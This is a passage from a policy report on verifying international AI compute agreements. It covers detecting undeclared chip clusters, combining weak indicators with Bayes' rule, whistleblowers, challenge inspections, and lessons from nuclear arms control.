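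However, these are the costs of running models, not of training them, and they also fall when chips improve or companies cut their profit margins. Dividing out the 1.37-fold yearly improvement in computing per dollar that Rahman uses leaves a fall of about 9.5-fold a year from everything else, including competition. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall fall at 5- to 10-fold a year.

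A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. In its experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A verifier therefore cannot test a new method on a small cluster and assume that a rival got the same efficiency gain in a frontier run. The paper's figures for large runs are also uncertain, because they are extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments.

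An agreement that slowed research would slow this loss of precision. Rahman assumes that software would improve by only 50 percent a year under a strict treaty. But a state could break the rules on research as well as hardware. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which restricts both, an unexpectedly strong model could point to a violation without showing whether the state hid chips or an algorithm.

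### Other explanations for a strong model

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a US House committee that Chinese companies are close to the American frontier because of efficient models, smuggled chips, overseas compute and distillation. Under an agreement, only some of these would involve undeclared compute.

Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one, so the student benefits from compute that someone else used. Epoch AI's newsletter cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a 10^26 FLOP model, a student would need about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. But DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, and Chan argues that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent.

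A verifier can partly check this explanation, because copying a rival's commercial model requires sending it a large number of questions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported campaigns of this kind, and Anthropic named DeepSeek among those responsible. The companies' records might show how much material a developer collected, although these campaigns spread their requests over many accounts. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that DeepSeek's report on V4 does not confirm the suspicion that the company distilled GPT or Claude. The V4 report describes distillation only from DeepSeek's own models.

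Stolen weights would distort the inference even more, because a state that copied a rival's finished model would have a frontier system without training anything. A verifier relying on test scores might infer a 10^26 FLOP run that never took place. If the state released the model, the original developer could probably recognize its own weights, unless the state had retrained them heavily or allowed only remote access.

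Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular tests, or train it on test questions by accident. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured the trend in the quality-adjusted price of AI with and without the benchmarks that showed signs of such contamination. Excluding them barely changed the ranking of models but shifted the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, or a factor of about 1.6. A verifier could therefore rank two models correctly and still misjudge the compute behind them, so private tests with new questions would help.

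Reasoning models add another difficulty because they score higher when they have more time to work on an answer. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash performs comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget. By the formula above, V4-Flash took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, about a quarter as much as V4-Pro. A verifier would have to compare models at the same thinking budget, and a state offering only remote access could secretly increase its model's budget.

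Other omissions make the inferred total too low. The 6ND formula leaves out failed runs, experiments and much of the reinforcement learning, and a project can use a lot of compute on them without producing a better model. A state might use a large hidden cluster badly and produce no remarkable models.

A model's performance can at best suggest an undeclared training run, and it can hardly ever suggest undeclared chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, which could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days, 200 times as much as a 10^26 FLOP training run requires. A surprisingly strong Chinese model would therefore be no reason to think that China had more chips than it declared. Inspectors would first have to ask whether the model had been trained at a declared data center and the run falsely described.

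### Models that are never released

The method fails if the state keeps its model secret. A government that has hidden the chips, the electricity and the staff has little reason to let outsiders test the model. If it releases only ordinary models, a verifier learns almost nothing about whether it has a better one. A verifier is more likely to catch a company that wants to sell its model and understates the compute used to train it.

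A state's use of a secret model might still reveal that it exists. A sudden run of sophisticated cyberattacks, each exploiting a different unknown software flaw, could be one sign. But skilled people can produce the same pattern, and investigators often can't tell who carried out an attack. Attackers can also use a rival's model or a freely available one. An operation would therefore suggest a hidden model only if it exceeded what the best accessible models could do, not just those the state had declared.

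Public counts of cyberattacks may not be sensitive enough to reveal a hidden model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites Epoch AI data showing that the number of cyber incidents stayed flat after the arrival of Fable 5, a highly capable Anthropic model. Safeguards may explain part of this, and the counts miss intrusions that nobody discovers. A state that used a secret model sparingly for espionage would be even less likely to affect them.

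Unexpected scientific results are also weak evidence of hidden training. A state's laboratories might suddenly solve several hard problems in unrelated fields, but a proof or a drug design does not show whether a person or a model produced it. The state could also delay publication, credit human researchers or keep the most valuable results secret. But using a model heavily takes many chips, so the search for hardware may still find such a program.

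### Researchers who stop publishing

A lack of publications can also suggest secret work. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, searched foreign journals for new work on nuclear fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. He wrote to Stalin that these countries must be working on a bomb and urged the Soviet Union to start its own program. The army released him in 1943, after intelligence confirmed the Western work, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

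Flyorov was right that scientists were withholding their papers. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 request to release research held back from publication during the war. But he could not tell from the silence how far anyone had got. He suspected the Germans as well as the Americans and British, but Germany never came close to building a bomb. The Soviet government also had evidence besides his letter, since its agents had reported on the British project in 1941.

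A verifier could make Flyorov's method more systematic by tracking how often researchers publish on subjects such as large-scale training. If papers normally appear at random times, the chance of seeing none in a given period is e^(−n), where n is the number expected in that period. A researcher who publishes twice a year has a 37 percent chance of publishing nothing in six months. For a team that publishes 12 papers a year, the chance is 0.25 percent. The team's silence would be hard to attribute to chance, but it might have an ordinary cause, such as a new employer or a company's decision to protect its methods.

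The method also works only if researchers normally publish. Chan notes that many Chinese companies release their models' weights with detailed technical reports, while most top American models remain closed. A sudden stop in publishing would be easier to notice in China than at an American company that already publishes little. A careful state could keep its known researchers publishing minor results and staff the secret project with people nobody was tracking. And if an agreement restricted research on algorithms, as the draft treaty would, researchers who complied would stop publishing too.

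## Combining indicators and resolving suspicions

A team that stops publishing, a large new substation and a gap in a country's chip accounts can each have an innocent explanation. A verifier who finds several of these signs has to judge how strongly they point to undeclared activity when taken together, and then decide how to respond.

### How weak signs add up

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, combines indicators through their likelihood ratios. An indicator's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is to appear at a site with hidden compute than at a site without it. The rule works with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 1 percent probability means odds of 1 to 99.

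new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of each indicator

In an example with invented numbers, analysts give an industrial building a 1 percent chance of containing a hidden cluster. They then learn that it has an unusually large substation (likelihood ratio 5), that it releases a lot of warm water (4), and that a company suspected of chip smuggling has delivered goods there (6). If the three signs are independent, the odds become 1/99 × 5 × 4 × 6, or about 1.2 to 1, which is a probability of 55 percent. Any one sign alone would have left the probability below 6 percent.

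But the substation and the warm water may have the same innocent cause. Nearly all the electricity a building uses turns into heat, so a chemical plant with a large substation would probably release warm water as well. If every such plant does, the water adds nothing to what analysts learned from the substation. Its ratio drops from 4 to 1, and the probability falls from 55 to 23 percent. Often the overlap is only partial. If the water's ratio were 2, the probability would be 38 percent.

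Sources can also overlap, as the CNAS and Epoch AI estimates of chip smuggling did. Before multiplying two ratios, analysts should check whether a single ordinary explanation or mistaken source could account for both signs.

The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. Starting at 1 percent assumes that analysts already had some reason to look at the building. If they had picked it at random from 2,000 candidates, only one of which was an undeclared data center, the same evidence would raise the probability to about 6 percent, even if the three signs were fully independent.

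### False alarms

If a verifier screens those 2,000 sites with a test that wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent ones, the test will produce about 40 false leads. Even if it never misses the one real cluster, a flagged site has only a 1 in 41 chance of containing it.

A list of 2,000 candidates is realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Telephone exchanges, cold stores, cryptocurrency mines and factories that run day and night also use power as steadily as data centers do. For clusters of around 100 H100e, the list would be far longer, because an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers are above 0.1 MW. The same test would produce 200 to 600 false leads from those data centers alone.

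Using several tests helps, but the verifier has to choose how many must flag a site before it counts as suspicious. The table assumes three independent tests, each of which detects half of clandestine sites and flags 2 percent of innocent ones.

| Investigate a site if | Chance of catching the real site | False leads among 2,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| At least one test flags it | 88 percent | 118 |
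| At least two tests flag it | 50 percent | 2 |
| All three tests flag it | 13 percent | Almost none |

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that combining independent methods makes detection more likely. That is true if the verifier follows up every site that any test flags, but doing so also produces many more false leads. A sensible compromise is to run cheap checks on every site, look up permits and deliveries for those that stand out, and inspect only the few that remain suspicious.

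Secrecy around a building project is weak evidence of a hidden cluster because many ordinary projects are secretive too. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found confidentiality agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments are wrapped in secrecy*. Many officials defended the agreements as standard practice and said their areas could lose business by refusing them. The count covers localities rather than individual projects, but if the same share of ordinary projects, 81 percent, had such an agreement and every hidden cluster did, the likelihood ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.2. Finding an agreement would then raise a suspicion of 1 percent to only about 1.2 percent.

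### Matching signs to ways of hiding

The signs worth looking for depend on how the state is hiding its compute. The table gives rough judgments for a cluster of about 13,000 H100e.

| Way of hiding | Strong signs | Weak signs | Little or no sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled training in a declared data center | Power readings from the chips, re-run jobs, cluster staff | Test scores of released models | Satellite images, chip balance, equipment purchases |
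| Undeclared room at a declared site | Rooms that differ from the plans, racks filmed at the loading dock | Site's electricity meter, chip balance | Satellite images |
| Ordinary-looking building | Missing registered chips, cooling equipment seen from above | Grid connection, equipment orders | Monitoring of declared chips |
| Many small sites | Missing registered chips, central purchasing staff | Internet traffic, local technicians | Satellite images, electricity use |
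| Cluster abroad behind a shell company | Cloud company's records and staff | Company registers, advance payments | Electricity use and satellite images at home |
| Underground or military site | Missing registered chips, construction and operating staff | Spoil, guards, power lines, warm water | Rooftop cooling equipment |

Missing chips appear as a strong sign for three of the six methods, but only if the state registered them. A verifier looking for a cluster built from an older stockpile would depend much more on evidence from buildings and people.

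Some signs are hard to suppress together because hiding one makes another more visible. Wasil and colleagues note that a state can evade satellites by putting a data center underground, and can limit whistleblowing by keeping the organization small. Doing both is difficult because excavation requires extra crews. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about data centers on the seabed. A state may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of underwater data centers, which would expose the project to that company's staff.

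Inside a declared data center, a power meter and random checks of the logs work well together. The best disguise against Kimpson and colleagues' power-based detector needed at least 93 percent more compute, so a 90-day training run would take at least 174 days on the same chips. The operator would have to invent false descriptions for the extra work, and inspectors could catch any of them by re-running a sample of the logged work.

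Counting chips and testing them also work well together. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that inspectors compare the serial numbers in a data center with those reported to BIS. A state that moves chips to a hidden site could leave behind dummies with copied serial numbers, but the dummies would fail if inspectors tried to run a computation on them.

Even when two indicators are both hard to hide, the second can add little to the first if other kinds of facility show both. A large cluster needs a power supply and a way to remove heat, but so does a steelworks. Fast network equipment would add more to evidence of heavy power use, because a steelworks has little need for it.

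### The people who would know

Someone who has worked in a hidden cluster can settle questions that satellite images cannot. Baker and colleagues estimated how many people might know about a large training run by counting those credited in the papers on three models.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

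The companies counted contributors differently, and the totals probably omit many people who built or maintained the data centers. A secret program could also manage with fewer researchers, since it would have no product to launch.

Hiding a whole cluster involves more kinds of people than mislabeling work in a declared one. Both involve researchers, the officials who gave the orders, and anyone who helped defeat the monitoring. A hidden cluster also involves builders, guards, equipment suppliers, and purchasing, finance and legal staff. Scher and Thiergart think international rules backed by whistleblower programs may be enough to detect a secret chip supply chain, a still larger undertaking.

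The effect of insiders' loyalty is easy to underestimate. If each insider independently has a chance q of reporting the program, the chance that at least one of N insiders reports it is 1 − (1 − q)^N. The values of q here are invented.

| Chance that each person reports | 85 insiders | 287 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 57 percent | 94 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 8 percent | 25 percent |

By this formula, a state would gain more from making its staff ten times less likely to talk than from cutting their number by 70 percent. It could make them less likely to talk by choosing people it trusts, watching them closely and telling each one as little as possible. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear because it depends on how loyal the staff are.

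A whistleblower program is meant to raise q. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes secure and anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. The SEC has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But its whistleblowers live under a government that wants their reports, while an engineer in a secret state program would be reporting on their own government.

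Encrypted messaging does little to protect a whistleblower whose computer and office are under surveillance. Baker and colleagues propose that states regularly send relevant employees to a building secured by the verifier. All visits would last equally long, so that a whistleblower would not stand out by staying longer. Each employee could privately check the employer's declarations about their own work. Even an employee unaware of any violation might notice, for example, that the declared project had used far fewer chips than the logs showed.

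The weakness of this plan is that a state would not send the staff of a hidden cluster. The verifier could use publications and social media to check whether the employee list was complete, but guards and electricians seldom publish. The visits are therefore better for exposing mislabeled work at known companies than for finding an unknown site.

Interviews can also reveal a violation that nobody intended to report. Inspectors can question several people separately and compare their accounts of who worked where and on what. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee an interview to prevent misconduct, but an official in the room could also frighten the researcher into silence. A suspicious polygraph result would at most be a reason to investigate further. The CIA and the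 National Security Agency (NSA) require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

National intelligence agencies don't need the suspected state's cooperation to recruit informants, intercept communications, or look for unusual payments or hiring. US arms treaties with Moscow, from SALT I to New START, explicitly allowed each side to use its own technical means, such as satellites, and forbade interference with them. A country without strong agencies could rely to some extent on the United States and China to watch each other, but it could not easily check an accusation if the accuser refused to reveal the source. Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programs, because only its chips and data centers leave much of a physical footprint.

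Automation may reduce the number of potential witnesses. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that behavior, but the people who removed it would know about the violation. The state would also still need people to build and maintain the cluster.

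### From suspicion to inspection

A state can hide a lot of compute from a verifier that acts only on proof. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's *additional research for plan a* (2026), a reader quotes the group's estimate that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate assumes that China begins a year before the deal. The median is 1.5 million H100e, enough for about 115 clusters of 13,000, before any attempt to find the clusters. The group calls its uncertainty substantial, and its members' intuitions differed.

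Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous evidence:

- ask the state for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts;
- investigate the suspected site or organization with more interviews, samples and satellite images;
- agree on more intrusive checks, such as letting inspectors read code that is normally confidential;
- in an extreme case, demand that the state turn off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.

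Requesting an explanation imposes so little burden that it is justified at 23 percent, or even well below that. An honest state can often settle the matter with a contract or a floor plan, while a dishonest one has to supply details that inspectors can check. But asking also alerts the state that someone has noticed the site. If the evidence is already strong and the hardware is easy to move, the verifier may do better to request a challenge inspection immediately.

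The Chemical Weapons Convention provides the clearest legal model. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state cannot legally refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power, so there is no record of how well it works against a state with something to hide. For AI, Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. That would help prevent harassment, but each additional person who knew about a search could warn the host country.

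Inspectors would have to limit their visits to the best leads. The New START nuclear treaty allowed the United States and Russia each up to 18 on-site inspections per year. At that rate, visiting all 41 sites flagged in the screening example would take more than two years.

Refusing an inspection is an indicator, and its strength depends on how often an innocent state would refuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a guilty state refuses 80 percent of requests and an innocent one 20 percent. The likelihood ratio is 4, and a refusal raises the suspicion from 23 percent to 55 percent. At a military base, an innocent state might refuse 60 percent of the time because it has other secrets to protect. The ratio would then be 1.3, and a refusal would raise the suspicion from 23 percent to only 29 percent. North Korea, for example, resisted a visit to Kumchang-ri for months, and the tunnels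 turned out to be empty.

An agreement can make refusal more informative by giving honest states fewer reasons to refuse, for example by letting a military base cover its weapons during an inspection. A state that still refused would find it harder to explain why. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could define failing to cooperate as itself a violation, so that other members could respond without first proving what was inside the building.

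Delay is harder to interpret, because arranging access to a sensitive site takes some time even for an honest state. But the verifier loses evidence in the meantime. A state could truck away the racks of a 13,000-H100e cluster in a few days, or finish the training run in three months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state with existing chips might move so quickly that others would have little time to stop it. The deadline for access therefore has to be in hours, and satellites should watch the exits from the moment the verifier requests access. If trucks leave before the inspectors arrive, the verifier can ask where they went.

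## Whether the absence of hidden compute can be certified

A search may find nothing because the state has no hidden cluster or because the search was poor. The more likely the search was to find a cluster if one existed, the more a clean result should reassure a verifier.

### What a clean search shows

Let p be the probability of hidden compute before the search, and d the chance that the search would find it. If inspectors follow up every false lead and still find nothing, Bayes' rule gives:

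remaining probability = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

If analysts start with a 10 percent suspicion that hidden compute exists and a search finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2 percent if the search had an 80 percent chance of detecting it, or about 5 percent if it had only a 50 percent chance.

| Suspicion before the search | d = 20 percent | d = 50 percent | d = 80 percent | d = 95 percent |
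|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.8 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 10 percent | 8 percent | 5 percent | 2 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 44 percent | 33 percent | 17 percent | 5 percent |
| 90 percent | 88 percent | 82 percent | 64 percent | 31 percent |

Inspectors can calculate d when they sample from a known list, such as the logged jobs of a declared data center. Nobody has a list of the places where a state might hide a cluster, so d for a whole country is a judgment. That judgment has to be based on the hiding method a competent state would choose, and d falls as the cluster gets smaller.

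Repeating the search helps less when d is uncertain. Suppose analysts think their search is equally likely to find 80 percent of hidden clusters or only 20 percent. If they start with a suspicion of 10 percent, one clean search lowers it to about 5 percent, the same as if they knew that d was 50 percent. Five clean searches lower it to 1.8 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if d were known to be 50 percent, because a poor search could easily miss the same cluster five times. The state may also start a new project between searches, which would raise the suspicion again.

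A government could estimate d by setting up mock clusters at home, telling almost nobody where they are, and asking its analysts to find them using only the kinds of evidence they would have abroad. If the analysts found ten out of ten, the government could be 95 percent confident that they would find at least 74 percent of clusters hidden in the same way. The result would not apply to clusters hidden by methods the exercise left out.

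### The IAEA's broader conclusion

For more than 20 years, the IAEA has published findings on whether states' nuclear declarations are complete. If a state has only the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA concludes at most that the state's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material did if the state also applies the Additional Protocol.

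To draw the broader conclusion, the agency must find no indication that the state diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities. This is a claim about all the state's nuclear material, based on a wide search that found no sign of anything else. The agency does not attach a probability to it.

Before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, its analysts have to evaluate the state as a whole and resolve any open questions, which can take years. South Korea brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force in February 2004. That August it disclosed that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. The agency first drew the broader conclusion for South Korea in 2008. For 2021 it drew the conclusion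 for 72 of the 132 eligible states. It has never done so for Iran, even for the years when Iran applied the protocol.

The agency reviews the conclusion every year and can withhold it if new questions arise. Once it has drawn the conclusion for a state, it can carry out fewer routine inspections there. An AI agreement could likewise reward states that allow a wide search with fewer checks at their declared data centers. But if the conclusion was wrong, the lighter checks would also make it easier to mislabel training at those data centers.

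### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In 1991, inspectors learned that they had missed a large secret weapons program in Iraq. In 2003 they found no program, and none existed, but the United States did not believe them.

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002 under a Security Council resolution that gave them access to any site. By March 7, 2003, the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 that inspectors had not visited before. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapon programme".

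Nine days later US Vice President Dick Cheney said in a television interview that "Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong" and argued that the agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Iraq was doing. The invasion began on March 20. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it.

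Cheney's argument was about d, the chance that inspectors would find a secret program if one existed, and the record from before 1991 gave it some support. As the table shows, someone who began 90 percent sure of a secret program and thought inspectors had only a 20 percent chance of finding it would still be 88 percent sure after a search that found nothing. Even a search with an 80 percent chance of success would have left them 64 percent sure.

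But the inspectors had also checked the evidence behind the suspicion. American analysts thought Iraq wanted high-strength aluminum tubes for centrifuges. The inspectors examined the purchases and found them consistent with Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets. They also established that documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were forgeries. These findings should have lowered the starting figure of 90 percent, regardless of how likely anyone thought the inspectors were to find a hidden plant. A verifier who wants doubters to accept a clean result should therefore ask them what their suspicion is based on and investigate that first.

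A state that scrapped AI chips before an agreement without letting anyone watch could be left with a gap in its chip accounts that no later inspection could close. Iraq had this problem with its chemical weapons. It destroyed many weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and could not prove how many. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, reported that Iraq could not account for about 6,500 chemical bombs.

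### How much compute China could divert

*Covert AI Projects* estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, with a median of 1.5 million H100e, before the United States had unambiguous evidence. It is a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026 that presents its Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, require companies to publish all AI research, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

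The estimate is for what remains after a large effort to account for chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarizes the steps. Most chips are in data centers too large to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and inspectors at the factories would follow every new chip. Alexander estimates that investigators would find 98.5 percent, which leaves 1.5 percent, slightly above the top of the published range.

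The estimate assumes that China has a one-year head start and that both governments act competently. A state that started earlier might hide more, and a search after the deal might find some of what it hid.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range corresponds to roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was about 3 percent of the world total at the time, about twice the AI Futures Project's upper figure of 1.4 percent. The shares aren't directly comparable, because many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centers that China would declare. But smugglers moved that many without a state program behind them, so a determined government might hide more than 1.4 percent.

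### What a hidden project could achieve

With 1.5 million H100e, a state could repeat a training run the size of GPT-5's in about half a day. The AI Futures Project still expects such a project to need a long time to become decisive, because the group compares its compute with that of the leading companies. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the group wrote that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute those companies had before the deal.

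Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, gives the group's best guess that a tenfold cut in compute makes the final acceleration toward superintelligence six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, then:

slowdown = (compute ratio)^0.78

A project with 30 times less compute would be about 14 times slower, or between 6 and 22 times slower at the ends of Larsen's interval. In the scenario, the deal comes about a year before the companies would have built superintelligence, so the hidden project would need around 14 years for that last year of work, or about six at the fast end of the interval. The 14-year estimate fits Alexander's summary that the project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

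Hardware failures would slow the project further. At the annual failure rate of about 9 percent that Meta recorded, only 39 percent of the chips would still work after ten years if the operator did not repair or replace the failed ones.

The group's member estimated a chance of around 10 percent that a covert project would, before 2040 and without being detected, build an AI as good as the top human experts. In the same comment, the member estimated a chance of about 50 percent that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by then. On these figures, hidden compute is a smaller threat to the plan than a breakdown of the agreement, although suspicion of hidden compute could contribute to a breakdown.

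These are modeled guesses, and Larsen acknowledges that they depend on many assumptions. The estimate of the slowdown is central to them, and it is uncertain mostly because it is unclear how fast AI software is improving. Larsen also asks whether governments could soon take steps that would make covert projects much less viable.

### Leaked algorithms and the critics

Under Plan A companies publish their research, so a hidden project could use every improvement in algorithms as soon as it appeared. If public algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a project with a thirtieth of the leading companies' compute could match what they were able to train at the time of the deal. That gain would take about three years if efficiency tripled each year, 18 months if it grew tenfold each year, and more than eight years at the 50 percent a year that Rahman assumes under a strict treaty.

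The plan aims to get most progress from larger declared data centers and as little as possible from better algorithms, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data center. The AI Futures Project expects publication to help slow algorithmic progress, since companies have less reason to pay for discoveries that their rivals can use immediately. Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, has since accepted that regulation would have to produce most of the slowdown.

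A critic in the discussion of the scenario doubts that regulators could do this. Officials would have to judge a stream of small, technical changes from many countries, and the critic expects them to slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two. The critic would rather destroy the factories and machines that make AI chips, which are physical and which governments can find and count. The critic also thinks espionage would more likely than not uncover a covert project.

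An author replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has vastly more, but might gain a large one if nobody else had any. A ban therefore makes a hidden cluster easier to recognize as a violation but also more dangerous.

Stolen model weights would invalidate the calculation. In the scenario, the governments become confident that they can prevent such theft before they let companies build more capable models. Larsen says the plan depends partly on their being able to reach that confidence. Larsen also wants better ways to limit what a project could gain by training on other models' answers.

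In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that countries could misuse their declared compute. Plan A lets countries build enormous data centers but restricts what they do there. A government could break the deal by using those data centers for forbidden research, and Davidson argues that a verifier who took several days to notice might be too late. On this view, even a verifier who found every hidden cluster could still face a sudden violation with far more compute than any hidden project would have.

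Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even with verification, rivals would have to trust the initial declaration of how many chips exist, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and whoever settles disputes. The initial declaration matters most for completeness, because if its count is wrong, accurate tracking afterwards will carry the error forward for as long as the agreement lasts.

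### More assurance, more secrets

Critics could answer many of these doubts by demanding more inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that each added measure of assurance may expose secrets, and uses a dispute about nuclear testing to show how governments have handled this tradeoff.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so verifying the ban required on-site inspections of unexplained tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections would have provided assurance but also opportunities for spying. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests,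 the kind that required inspections.

Daley describes the figures of three and seven inspections as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept. Neither was a scientific result. Suppose, with an invented number, that 70 tremors a year remained unexplained and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random would have had a 4 percent chance of visiting the right place with three inspections and a 10 percent chance with seven. Better leads would have raised both chances, but neither number of inspections could have ruled out a test.

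For AI, Daley expects the old difficulties to make each other worse. A state that limits access to protect its secrets leaves its rival uncertain. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite that uncertainty and demand more access. Better AI analysis helps the verifier find violations, but also lets it learn more about other things from the same data. Detailed electricity records, for example, might show both that a region has no hidden cluster and where its weapons factories are. The state that supplied them would have a reason to supply less next time.

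The trade-off is milder for some measures than for others. Cryptographic proofs and checks of a room's power and cooling reveal little beyond what the verifier needs. Searching for undeclared chips is harder to limit in this way because it may require purchasing records, interviews and visits to closed bases, all of which reveal a lot to a rival whether or not a cluster exists. Daley's argument therefore applies most strongly to completeness.

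Daley suggests a weaker agreement than a cap on AI, in which each side would declare its large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them so that neither was surprised. Both could keep developing AI, so each would gain less from hiding a run, and failing to detect one would therefore do less harm. But Daley assumes that both sides want such a deal. A country that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to warn its rival.

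### Nothing hidden, or nothing large enough to matter soon

No search can establish that a country contains no undeclared AI chips. Arms control has usually had a more limited aim. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. The IAEA applies a similar standard to declared nuclear material, with goals for both quantity and time. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn either into a weapon, and allows a year for natural uranium, which takes far more work to make into a weapon.

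An AI certificate could follow the same form and give the amount of hidden compute the verifier might have missed and the time a state would need to do something dangerous with it. By the conversion used earlier, 1,000 H100s would take 3.2 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 10,000 would take 117 days. A verifier confident that a state's total hidden compute was below 10,000 H100e would have to repeat the search about every four months to rule out a complete 10^26 FLOP run.

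Better algorithms would shorten these periods. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a state with 1,000 hidden H100s could wait a year, train with the improved methods for 13 months, and have its model in about two years instead of 3.2. Alexander adds that once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, agreements that do not rely on trust become impossible, because anyone could hide that much hardware.

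The certificate would have to cover a state's total hidden compute, since the state could connect several clusters or use them for different parts of a project. This makes the AI Futures Project's median estimate of 1.5 million H100e of hidden compute hard to reconcile with any fixed limit on training. A verifier who might have missed that much hardware could not certify that a state had no capacity for a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take less than a day. The verifier could certify only that any hidden project was far smaller than the declared ones. That may be enough under Plan A, which relies on the declared projects staying ahead, but not under an agreement meant to prevent anyone from building a certain kind of AI.

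Much of the disagreement about feasibility follows from these different aims:

- AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is the most optimistic, arguing that inspectors with simple methods could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to conduct unnoticed. But the methods it describes there, such as questioning employees and examining equipment, work at laboratories and data centers that inspectors already know about.
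- Baker and colleagues expect rules on large-scale computing to become verifiable if states invest in research first, but they do not claim that anyone could find every small cluster.
- Scher and colleagues at MIRI want limits that cover even small clusters, combined with restrictions on research so that a cluster the verifier missed would remain less useful.
- Skeptics such as Davidson and Friedman doubt that verification could be fast or trustworthy enough for agreements on this scale.

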